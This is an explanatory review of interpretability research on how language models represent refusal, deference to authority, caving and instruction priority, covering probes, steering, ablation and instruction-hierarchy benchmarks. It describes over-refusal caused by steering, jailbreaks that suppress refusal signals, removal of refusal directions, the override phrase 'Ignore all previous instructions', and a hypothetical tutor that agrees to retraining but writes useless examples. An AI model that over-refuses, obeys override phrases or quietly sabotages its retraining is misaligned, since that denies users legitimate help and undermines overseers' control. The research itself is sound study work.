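# Locating deference, authority and acceptance of correction inside language models

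## What is being looked for, and how researchers look

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. Companies train these networks further to make chat assistants that follow instructions, decline some requests and give a developer's instructions priority over a user's. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a network as it produces output. Some of this research looks for the internal states that make a model refuse a request, follow one instruction over another, accept an expert's claim, or yield when someone objects. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026.

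Suppose a school runs a chat model as a chemistry tutor. The system prompt, text the developer places before every conversation, tells the model to answer in English. A pupil asks for answers in French, so the model has to follow one instruction and drop the other. The pupil then asks how to make a poisonous gas at home, and the model refuses. The pupil next asks which metal has the highest melting point, and the model correctly answers tungsten. The pupil's mother takes over and writes that she is a metallurgist and that the answer is rhenium. The model may take her word for it. If it doesn't, she asks "Are you sure?", and it may then switch to rhenium even though she has given no reason. Finally, a member of staff writes that the school will retrain the tutor next week to give hints instead of answers, and asks it to help write the training examples. The model may help, object, or agree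 and then write useless examples.

Deference means letting another party's instruction or claim settle what the model says or does, and all five moments loosely fit this definition. (In the refusal, the other party is the developer, whose training rules out the pupil's request.) The language conflict and the refusal concern instructions, while the metallurgist makes a claim about the world. Authority is the standing of a source, which can be a channel, like the system prompt, or a person, like the metallurgist. "Are you sure?" adds no new evidence. A model that responds by dropping a correct answer is caving, while one that replaces a wrong answer with the right one is correcting itself. Both are forms of correction-acceptance, which covers any change of answer, plan or goal because someone says it is wrong. Sycophancy overlaps with caving but is broader, since it includes any agreement with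 the user or praise that goes beyond what the evidence warrants. The retraining request tests corrigibility, the willingness to be modified, retrained or shut down by those responsible for the system.

A language model that backs down when asked "Are you sure?" does not necessarily follow orders easily, since such behaviours can have different origins in training. Developers train refusal with one set of examples and the ranking of instructions with another, and trust in experts could come from the ordinary text that the model first learned to predict, where experts are usually right. Tests already show that models respond differently to different kinds of authority. *Who is In Charge?* (2025), a study of conflicts between roles, cites earlier tests in which models obeyed system prompts weakly but complied strongly with cues of authority or expertise. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority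 Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models the same wrong answers under two labels. A note crediting the answer to a verified source misled most of the models more than a user who claimed to be an expert did. Finding out whether these behaviours also have different mechanisms inside the model requires other methods.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises step by step.

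The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer adds its output to it, so that whatever one layer writes stays available to later ones unless something cancels it. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads read the residual streams at the current and earlier positions and add what they fetch to the current one. A small network called a multilayer perceptron then processes each position by itself and adds its result. For one position and one layer, the update is:

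new h = old h + (output of the attention heads) + (output of the perceptron)

The value of h at a given layer and position is called an activation. After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts h into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

Attention heads take information only from the current position and earlier ones. In the tutoring example, the words "I am a metallurgist" can therefore affect the answer only through the residual streams at those words or at later positions. A researcher looking for the effect has to choose a layer and a position, and may find nothing if either is wrong.

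Activations aren't labelled with the concepts they represent, so most of the search relies on a guess about how networks organise them. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and the concept is present to the degree that the activation points that way. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong form, in which every concept has a direction, from a weak form, in which some do. The strong form has counterexamples, such as the circle in which two open models, GPT2-small and Mistral 7B, arrange the days of the week. The weak form is safer but also harder to refute. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the strong claim is almost certainly false, but that directions approximate enough human concepts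 to be useful.

Whether researchers find a concept inside a model can depend on how they define it. In an experiment that Lee and colleagues retell, researchers trained a small network on records of the board game Othello and tried to read the colour of the discs from its activations. They got 62 to 75 per cent right when they labelled discs as black or white, but 99 per cent when they labelled them as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. The network represented the board linearly, but in terms of the player to move rather than colour. A failed search for "authority" could have the same explanation. Lee and colleagues therefore hold that a claim about a linear representation is meaningful only for a stated model, location, definition of the concept and dataset.

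### Tools that read activations

A linear probe is the most common tool for reading activations. Researchers train it on labeled activations, for instance a thousand marked either "the model went on to follow the expert" or "it did not". The probe multiplies each activation h by a weight vector w, number by number, and adds up the products (the dot product, h · w). Training adjusts w until high sums go with one label and low sums with the other. The trained probe then computes the same sum for new activations.

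Difference-in-means takes the same input and needs no training. The researcher averages the activations of each class and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction. In a made-up example where each activation has only two numbers, two prompts with an expert's claim give (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two prompts without one give (1, 2) and (3, 0). The averages are (5, 2) and (2, 1), so the direction is (3, 1). Its dot products with the activations are 13 and 21 for the expert prompts, and 5 and 9 for the others. The point halfway between the two averages gives 12, and a threshold of 12 separates the classes.

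The direction includes every average difference between the two groups, even ones the researchers didn't intend. If the expert prompts were also longer, and the second number tracked length, the 1 in (3, 1) would reflect length. Kumar and Chopra acknowledge a similar problem with their authority direction. They compared prompts with an endorsement to prompts without one, so their direction mixes the authority of an endorsement with its presence.

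Researchers usually report how well such a reading works with two numbers, balanced accuracy and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Plain accuracy is misleading when one class is much more common than the other. If the user wins 90 of 100 conflicts with the system prompt, a probe that always outputs "user" is right 90 per cent of the time. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class. This probe gets 100 per cent on the user's wins and zero on the others, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, which is chance. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half, so it needs no threshold. Chance is again 0.5, and a perfect ranking is 1. In the made-up data, both expert prompts score higher than both of the others, so the AUROC is 1. If we add a prompt without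 an expert at (5, 1), it scores 16, which is higher than one of the two expert prompts. Five of the six pairs of expert and non-expert prompts are still in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83.

The logit lens applies the model's own unembedding step to an intermediate activation, as if it came from the last layer, and produces a ranked list of tokens. It needs no labels or direction. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran before building their tool, a philosophy student gave Llama-3.1-8B the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot". Several intermediate states ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer produced "co", presumably for "copilot". Researchers studying deference can use the lens to check whether the correct answer was leading in the middle of the network before the model gave the user's wrong one. The reading is rough, because later layers may overwrite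 a leading token and information the model relies on may never appear as a token.

Researchers who do not know in advance what to look for can use a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that also needs no labels. It converts an activation into a short list of active "features" from a very large dictionary, each with its own direction and strength. The sum of those directions, weighted by strength, should rebuild the original activation. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilding and the total activity of the features, which keeps the list short. The method assumes that a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving the concepts nearly perpendicular directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Their largest dictionary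 had about 34 million features, of which roughly 65 per cent were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. In each of their dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. Researchers name a feature by examining the texts that activate it. Templeton and colleagues found features for sycophancy and deception in this way, but warned against reading much into their existence, since a model can have a concept of lying without lying itself.

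### Tools that change activations

Steering adds a direction to the model's activations while it runs. Researchers choose a prompt, a direction v and a strength α, replace the activation h with h + αv, and look at the text the model then produces. In the two-number example, adding (3, 1) to the activation (1, 2) gives (4, 3), which scores 15 and falls on the expert side of the cut. If the model then accepts a wrong answer even though no expert has spoken, the direction can cause that behaviour.

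Ablation removes a direction or component from the model to test whether the behaviour depends on it. To remove a direction, the researcher scales v to length one and subtracts (h · v)v, the part of h that lies along v. The expert activation (6, 3) becomes (−0.3, 0.9), whose score is exactly 0, and the part perpendicular to v is unchanged. To remove a whole component, such as an attention head, the researcher can replace its output with zeros or with its average over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

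Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as Heimersheim and Nanda's "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs the second and replaces one activation with the saved one. If the output moves from Rome towards Paris, the copied activation carried information about the landmark. The method can find only what differs between the prompts, so using an Italian sentence about the Colosseum as the first prompt would locate information about the language instead. To study the effect of the metallurgist's stated profession, a researcher would pair her message with an identical one from somebody with no stated profession.

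The result also depends on the direction of copying. Copying activations from a run with the behaviour (clean) into a run without it (corrupted) shows which ones are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying from corrupted to clean shows which ones are necessary. The two tests can give different results. For example, if a model defers only when one component detects an expert and another detects a contradiction, restoring just one of them does nothing, but corrupting either one stops the behaviour. Networks also contain backup components that take over when a researcher disables the usual one, so a weak effect from ablation is poor evidence that a component is unused. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

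All seven tools need access to a model's activations, which companies do not give outsiders for their commercial models. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open models with 1 to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and it is uncertain how far the findings hold for the largest systems.

### Five tests

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a model represents a property, such as a speaker's authority. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property, so that the error can explain a failure. Five practical tests cover the first two criteria fairly well: whether the signal can be decoded on held-out data, whether it beats a baseline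 that uses only surface features, whether it transfers to new wordings, whether intervening on it changes the model's behaviour, and whether that change is selective. None of them directly addresses misrepresentation.

Decoding on held-out data means using a probe or direction to classify examples that were not used to fit it. Without this check, a high score may only show that the probe memorized its training examples. The review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a further check by Hewitt and Liang, who shuffled the labels at random and retrained the probe. If the probe still does well, it has memorized the examples. Even without memorization, a high score does not identify a unique direction. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), probes predicted whether the system prompt or the user would win a conflict with a balanced accuracy of 0.93 to 0.97 in three models, but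 equally accurate probes pointed in different directions.

The surface baseline is a classifier that uses only the text, not the model's activations. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting 500 concepts in texts. Using activations from two open models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, difference-in-means reached an average AUROC of 0.942 and linear probes 0.940. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, which makes the first two scores much less impressive. This comparison is especially important for deference, because prompts with an expert tend to contain words like "doctor" and "verified", and a probe can detect those words even if the model doesn't represent the expert's standing.

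A related mistake is to assume that a direction represents authority when it may encode only the phrase it was fitted on, such as "According to the verified source". To check whether the direction transfers, a careful study changes the phrase, moves it to another place in the prompt or switches the task. Kumar and Chopra made each of these changes for at least one of their interventions. They also fitted an authority direction on trivia questions and applied it without refitting to PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, where it still shifted the answers of four of their five open models.

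Researchers intervene on a model's internal states to test whether those states affect its behaviour, since being able to read a behaviour from a state doesn't establish that. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of refusal, the behaviour with the best-supported direction so far. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer, researchers can conclude that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it, since an earlier state could feed both the layer and the refusal. If changing the layer changes the refusal rate, they can conclude that the intervention works under the conditions tested, but not that they have found *the* mechanism. Wu and colleagues also steered with their directions and had another model rate the results from 0 to 2. Difference-in-means averaged 0.239 and the probes 0.098, although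 the two had been level at detection. Prompting the model for the concept scored 0.894. In Gemma-4, one of the models that Kumar and Chopra studied, the fitted direction tracked whether an endorsement was present but gave no reliable control over whether the model followed it.

Selectivity means that an intervention changes the target behaviour but not closely related ones. (Hewitt and Liang use the same word for the gap between a probe's scores on real and on shuffled labels.) It is the hardest of the five tests, because a large enough push in almost any direction disturbs a network somehow. One safeguard is to repeat the intervention with a meaningless direction of the same size. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which studies models' explanations of their own answers, shows why such controls matter. A cue in the prompt changed the models' decisions, and information about the cue could be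 recovered from the activations, but in the main analysis of three models no method gave evidence of causal sensitivity to the cue that survived its control. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) similarly concludes that an attention head can matter to a behaviour and carry decodable information without playing the role a researcher attributes to it.

The other safeguard is to measure related behaviours as well as the target one. *Who is In Charge?* tested a direction meant to restore obedience to the system prompt, but it made the model follow instructions in general. Kumar and Chopra fitted one direction to wrong answers from a verified source and another to wrong answers from a user, then tested the removal of each direction with both kinds of answer. In the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5, removing the source direction cut agreement with the source by 69.6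 percentage points and agreement with the user by 16.8. Removing the user direction cut agreement with the source by 10.8 points and agreement with the user by 41.6. Testing all four combinations showed that each removal mainly reduced agreement with the intended speaker but also reduced agreement with the other.

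## Refusal, the best-supported case

When the chemistry tutor declines to explain how to make a poisonous gas, its reply is easy to recognise because refusals often contain stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Researchers can also use public collections of requests that a model should or should not refuse. This makes refusal much easier to study than caving or trust in experts, and researchers have tested its internal signal more thoroughly. Those tests have also changed their understanding of what the signal is.

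### A single direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded activations at the markers that the chat format places between the user's message and the reply. They took the difference in means between the two sets at every layer and marker, which gave them many candidate directions. They then used 32 more prompts of each kind to pick the candidate that most affected refusal and least affected other behaviour.

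Adding this direction at one layer made the models refuse harmless instructions they normally follow. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B replied that it could not answer because yoga can be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, so refusal depends on it.

The researchers chose each direction for its effect, so the experiment shows that one direction is enough to produce refusal, but not whether others would work as well. Also, because models usually refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones, contrasting the two does not show whether the direction encodes the danger of a request, the decision to decline it, or both.

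### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until it controlled refusal, rather than averaging activations. Adding more of the direction had to make refusal more likely, and removing it had to stop the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

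They then looked for whole regions of such directions. A cone with N dimensions has N perpendicular basis vectors b₁ to b_N and contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is above zero. Negative values are excluded because they would let one basis vector work against another. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and found cones of up to five dimensions that controlled refusal in all the models they tested. The weakest samples got worse as the number of dimensions grew, though less so in larger models.

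A cone could still be a single mechanism that responds to several directions, because even perpendicular directions can interact when later layers transform activations non-linearly. Wollschläger and colleagues found a direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means one, and removing either weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a criterion stricter than perpendicularity, based on cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors scaled to length one (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular). Two directions are "representationally independent" if removing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions per model approximately met this criterion and still affected refusal more than random vectors did, although each new one was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, their effects also added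 together, which suggests more than one mechanism.

The researchers partly acknowledge a limit to this evidence. They trained every direction towards the same target answers, which they had generated with the difference-in-means direction, so the search favoured variations on a known effect. Such a search can also find vectors that change a model's behaviour but never occur in its normal operation. The researchers checked for this problem in one independent direction and found that changing the prompt alone could alter how strongly the activations expressed it.

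### Judging harm and declining

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the danger of a request from the decision to decline it. They studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and read activations at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last of the markers after it. At each position they computed the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then looked at the model's mistakes, harmful requests that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. Each mistake got the score

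s = cos(h, average for refused harmful requests) − cos(h, average for answered harmless requests)

so that a positive s means the activation h is closer to the refused harmful requests. At the end of the instruction, the mistakes mostly grouped by content, with harmful requests on the harmful side even when the model had answered them. At the last marker they grouped by outcome, and harmless requests that the model had refused fell on the refusal side.

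Difference-in-means at the two positions gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Their average cosine similarity in Llama 2 was only about 0.1. At the best layers, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse 94 per cent of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100 per cent. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. Since both directions can cause refusal, refusal rates alone can't show what each one encodes, so the researchers reversed the meaning of the reply. After each request they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not.

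For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the correct answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as expected if the model now treats the request as dangerous. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". But subtracting the refusal direction also tended to produce "Certainly", even though the request was no more dangerous than before. The refusal direction therefore seems closely tied to the wording of a reply, and Zhao and colleagues say it encodes surface-level refusal signals. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction of Gemma-2-9B-IT into parts that match categories of request, and similarly limits its claim to directions that affect refusal vocabulary.

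The distinction also helps explain some failures of safety training. In several kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get past a model's refusals), the refusal signal was low but the harmfulness signal often stayed high. Jailbreaks that relied on persuasion sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal too. A detector based on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 classified persuasive jailbreaks correctly 75 per cent of the time, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify unsafe prompts. Llama Guard 3 did better on jailbreaks built from fixed templates, classifying 91.4 per cent correctly, compared with 53.5 per cent for the harmfulness signal.

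### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't dangerous, such as those that lack necessary information, need an ability the model doesn't have, or assume that the model has a body. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, assembled 11 categories of requests from four public test sets. Six concern safety or policy, two concern the limits of the model's abilities, and two cover incomplete or unanswerable requests. The eleventh comes from a test of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each category in Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat, using 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 benign ones per category.

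In Gemma, the cosines between pairs of directions varied widely. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes were close, at 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and the over-refusal test were almost perpendicular, at −0.06. Sampling noise can't explain the gaps, because directions from different samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95. The results are compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal directions are similar across categories of risk. Four of the safety and policy categories, all from one test set, had cosines of 0.73 to 0.92 with each other, and the lowest values mostly involve refusals that have little to do with danger.

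Joad and colleagues then added each direction while the models answered 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. At the strength used in their main comparison, every direction made Gemma refuse 92 to 100 per cent of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100 per cent of the benign ones. Rates this high leave little room for differences between directions, so their tests at several strengths are more informative. The table gives some of these results for Gemma, with the percentage of harmful prompts refused before the slash and the percentage of benign prompts refused after it.

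| Category used to compute the direction | Cosine with the general safety direction | Refused at strength 30 | Refused at strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 1.00 | 97 / 59 | 100 / 100 |
| Help with crimes | 0.73 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 0.51 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 |
| Unsupported requests | 0.30 | 91 / 38 | 99 / 96 |
| Treating the model as human | 0.23 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 97 |
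| Incomplete requests | 0.13 | 92 / 38 | 98 / 88 |

At strength 30, the safety and policy directions caused many more refusals of benign prompts than the others. Much of this gap arises because some directions need more strength to have the same effect. The direction for treating the model as human reached 100 and 66 per cent at strength 60, almost the same figures as the crime direction at strength 30. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act like a single control knob.

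Two results fit this less well. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests hardly changed either rate, leaving them at 50 and 47 per cent. At strength 10, Gemma refused only 20 to 29 per cent of benign prompts, depending on the direction, well below its supposed starting rate of 50 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' account that both rates rise together.

The directions differ more clearly in the reasons they make the models give. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered with the direction for requests that treat the model as human replied that it was an AI and couldn't act in the real world. The direction for incomplete requests made it reply that it did not understand. In Gemma, all the refusals classified for the first direction cited the model's limits, but in Llama and Qwen the most common reason was still safety. *A Unified Mechanistic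 Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar pattern for two broader types of refusal. Adding either direction generally raised refusal rates, most strongly in Llama models, and which direction was added affected the reason the model gave.

To explain why different directions have such similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features at each of three layers of Gemma. For each of 11 categories, they ranked the features by how much more often each was active on harmful prompts that the model refused than on benign prompts that it answered. At each layer, between 878 and 893 of the top 1,000 features were the same for all 11 categories. The rest ranked in the top 1,000 for only some categories and matched particular styles, such as legal disclaimers. On this account, each direction is a different mixture of mostly shared features.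 Steering with the average of a category's top ten features also raised both refusal rates, while random features had much weaker effects.

The shared core may be smaller than it looks, because 10 of the 11 categories used the same pool of benign prompts and the lists were a hundred times longer than the sets used for steering. The meaning of the shared features is also unclear. A language model that labelled them from example prompts described one as "Malware and doxxing requests" in one dataset and as requests to transcribe attached media in another.

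Another of their checks raises doubts about the name "refusal direction". In Gemma they compared the usual direction (refused harmful minus answered benign) with one computed from benign prompts alone (refused benign minus answered benign). The second should isolate refusal better because all its prompts are benign, yet its cosine with the first was only about 0.10. They conclude that the usual direction reflects the contrast between harmful and benign requests and isn't a general refusal axis. This supports the distinction between harm and refusal, but it is in tension with Zhao and colleagues' finding that activations just before the reply group by outcome. The two teams used different models, and the direction from benign prompts was also less stable, so the disagreement is unresolved.

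### What stronger refusal costs

If a few features control refusal, a developer could strengthen them to make a model safer without retraining it. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft. They collected the features that were active while the model refused to write a manual for a firebomb, tested candidates on 250 other prompts, and selected the one that raised refusals most consistently. They then held that feature at a high value, 10 or 12, while the model ran. For comparison, they tried a system prompt that told the model to consider safety. The refusal figures below come from the WildGuard test set. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. All values are percentages.

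| Method | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Safety system prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Feature at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

The steered model lost accuracy because it gave more wrong answers, not because it refused to answer. The researchers found no refusals in its responses to these tests, and on MMLU it picked option C far more often than any other. Strengthening a feature for Western philosophy also reduced accuracy, in some cases by more, so O'Brien and colleagues attribute the loss to feature steering in general rather than to a conflict between safety and ability. The result was similar in a smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B, where refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 59.8 to 80.0 per cent and MMLU accuracy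 fell from 68.0 to 59.1 per cent.

Later work confirms that steering towards refusal causes over-refusal. When Joad and colleagues steered features in Gemma at their strongest setting, the model refused 65 to 100 per cent of benign prompts, depending on the category. They did not measure general ability. Wollschläger and colleagues reduced over-refusal by penalising directions that changed answers to harmless prompts. At any given rate of over-refusal, their directions made the models refuse more harmful requests than difference-in-means directions did. Some of the over-refusal may therefore come from imprecise directions, but it is unclear whether more precise ones would also prevent the loss in mathematics.

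### Refusal on the five tests

Refusal clearly passes the first test, decoding on held-out data. Zhao and colleagues found that new instructions the model refused had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, while those it answered averaged −0.14.

The evidence on the second, beating a surface baseline, is good but indirect. Some of it comes from harmless requests that models wrongly refuse, many of which contain words like "kill". A detector of alarming words would group these with the harmful requests, but their activations at the end of the instruction mostly fell on the harmless side. Joad and colleagues also rewrote the prompts used to find a direction, keeping the topic but inviting a different kind of refusal. In four of six cases, steering with the new direction shifted the stated reasons for refusing towards the intended kind, which the topic alone can't explain.

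Interventions on refusal transfer unevenly between kinds of request. The feature that O'Brien and colleagues found using one firebomb request raised refusals across many kinds of harm. But when Joad and colleagues removed a general safety direction, the models still refused many incomplete or unsupported requests, so those refusals must partly depend on something else.

Intervention gives the strongest result. Adding a refusal direction has made many open models refuse, including one with 72 billion parameters, well above the usual size in this research. *EmoRSS* (2026), a study of emotional prompts that cause over-refusal, also found that a refusal direction had larger effects than random controls.

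Selectivity is the weakest point. Strong steering makes models refuse harmless requests, and in Phi-3 Mini it damaged unrelated abilities. The directions are useful for changing how often a model refuses, but much less useful for changing which requests it refuses.

Research on refusal also provides some evidence on misrepresentation, the Harding criterion that the five tests do not directly address. Persuasive jailbreaks sometimes caused the model's harmfulness signal to register harmful requests as harmless. This internal error could explain why the model complied.

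### Why a refusal direction is not a deference direction

When the tutor refuses to explain how to make a poisonous gas, it goes against the pupil and may be following the developer's wishes. These experiments can't establish that the refusal signal reflects deference to the developer, because they varied what the user asked for but not who had forbidden it. In the basic contrast between harmful and harmless requests, the rule comes from training, so the conversation contains no competing instruction for the model to rank above the user's. Refusals of incomplete requests have even less to do with deference, because the model lacks the information it needs to answer.

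The effects of steering also count against this interpretation. A developer normally wants a chat model to answer questions about yoga, so a model steered to refuse them is not being more obedient to its developer. A direction for deference to the developer should make the model follow the developer's instructions whether they forbid an answer or require one.

To test for such a direction, researchers would have to keep the request the same and change the developer's instruction. The school could forbid answers in French in one system prompt and allow them in another. The direction would be a much better candidate if the refusal signal rose only under the ban, and if adding the direction made the tutor keep to English without declining other questions. O'Brien and colleagues came close to this comparison, since their safety system prompt raised refusals of unsafe requests. But they treated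 the prompt as an alternative to feature steering, so we cannot tell from their refusal rates whether the instruction worked through the same feature.

A weak refusal signal is equally poor evidence of deference to the user. The model may have treated the request as harmless, or a jailbreak may have suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. To separate obedience from judgements of harm, researchers need conflicts between two harmless instructions, like the one over which language the tutor should answer in.

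## Which instruction wins: system prompt against user

Developers train models on a rule for resolving conflicts between instructions, like the tutor's between English and French. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes the version developed at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Under this rule, instructions in the system prompt take precedence over the user's, and the user's take precedence over any in third-party text, such as a web page the model has retrieved.

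The rule still leaves users a lot of freedom. A chatbot that sells cars should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, because nothing in its instructions forbids it, but it shouldn't agree to sell a car for a dollar. Wallace and colleagues made training examples for both situations. For compatible instructions, they split a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish into pieces, put the pieces into messages of different rank, and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. For most incompatible ones, they trained it to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo was much better at keeping its system prompt secret. It also resisted jailbreaks better, although the training data contained none. However, it sometimes refused harmless requests.

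### How often models break the rule

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested six models on 100 everyday tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan. They combined each task with six pairs of incompatible demands, for example English against French, or at least 300 words against fewer than 50. They tested each pair both ways, with one demand in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. When the models received only one demand, they met it 75 to 91 per cent of the time. When the demands conflicted, the average share of replies that met only the system prompt's demand ranged from 9.6 per cent for a Qwen model to 45.8 per cent for GPT-4o mini. It was 16.4 per cent for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, not much higher than the 10.1 per cent for its 8-billion-parameter counterpart.

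Stating the priority helped only partly. When the system prompt included the sentence "You must always follow this constraint", GPT-4o had the best result on short prompts, at 63.8 per cent. The models rarely mentioned the conflict. The larger Llama model did so most often, in 20.3 per cent of replies, and even then it followed the user more often than the system prompt.

Models that grade replies make a similar mistake. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that most judge models it tested did significantly worse than random guessing on prompts with frequent conflicts between system and user, because they tended to prefer replies that obeyed the user. A developer who trained a model with such a judge could end up rewarding it for obeying the user over the system prompt.

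Obedience rates are hard to interpret on their own, however. Geng and colleagues found that models have strong biases towards certain demands, whether they come from the system prompt or the user. A model that nearly always writes in English will look obedient when the system prompt specifies English and disobedient when it specifies French, even if it treats system and user instructions the same way.

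### Measuring the effect of the channel

*How Language Models Choose Sides* deals with this problem by testing the same two demands in different channels and in a single one. The benchmark has 41 pairs of incompatible demands about language, format, wording and style, such as JSON (a structured data format) against plain prose. Short programs check which demand a reply meets. The researchers tested eight models in four conditions:

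- the system prompt makes a demand and the user only sets a task;
- the user makes a demand and there is no system prompt;
- the system prompt and the user make opposing demands;
- the user's message contains both demands.

The researchers put each demand in the system prompt in some cases and in the user message in others, and varied the wording of the conflicts, which gave 114,800 prompts per model. When the demands conflicted, models followed the system prompt between 10% and 96% of the time, depending on the model. Inability to meet the demands can't explain the low scores, because every model complied at least 94% of the time when given a single demand.

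To isolate the effect of the channel, the researchers calculated what they call the System Authority Delta:

delta = (rate at which the system prompt's demand wins) − (rate at which the first demand wins when both are in the user's message)

The natural baseline for a demand in the system prompt is the first of two demands in a user's message, because the system prompt also comes first. Suppose a model follows the first demand 40 per cent of the time when the user makes both. If it follows that demand 60 per cent of the time when it comes from the system prompt, the delta is +0.20, and the system prompt has given the demand more authority. If it follows the demand only 10 per cent of the time, the delta is −0.30, and the model would have followed it more often in the user's message.

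| Model | System Authority Delta | Effect of the system channel |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 | Strengthens a demand |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | Strengthens a demand |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 | Strengthens a demand |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 | None |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 | None |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | Weakens a demand |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 | Weakens a demand |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | Weakens a demand |

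The score for Gemma-3-27B is a useful check on the measure. Its chat format has no system role and pastes the system prompt into the user's message, so the delta should be close to zero. Gemma-3-27B also mentioned the conflict in 34.3 per cent of its replies, far more than any other model, which shows that a model can detect a conflict without resolving it by role.

The models also reacted differently to forceful wording. When the user wrote "Ignore all previous instructions", the two Llama models obeyed the system prompt at a rate of 0.02 or less, while the three models with a clearly positive delta had no comparable drop in obedience. A system prompt that claimed absolute priority raised gpt-oss-20b's obedience by 0.27 but barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's.

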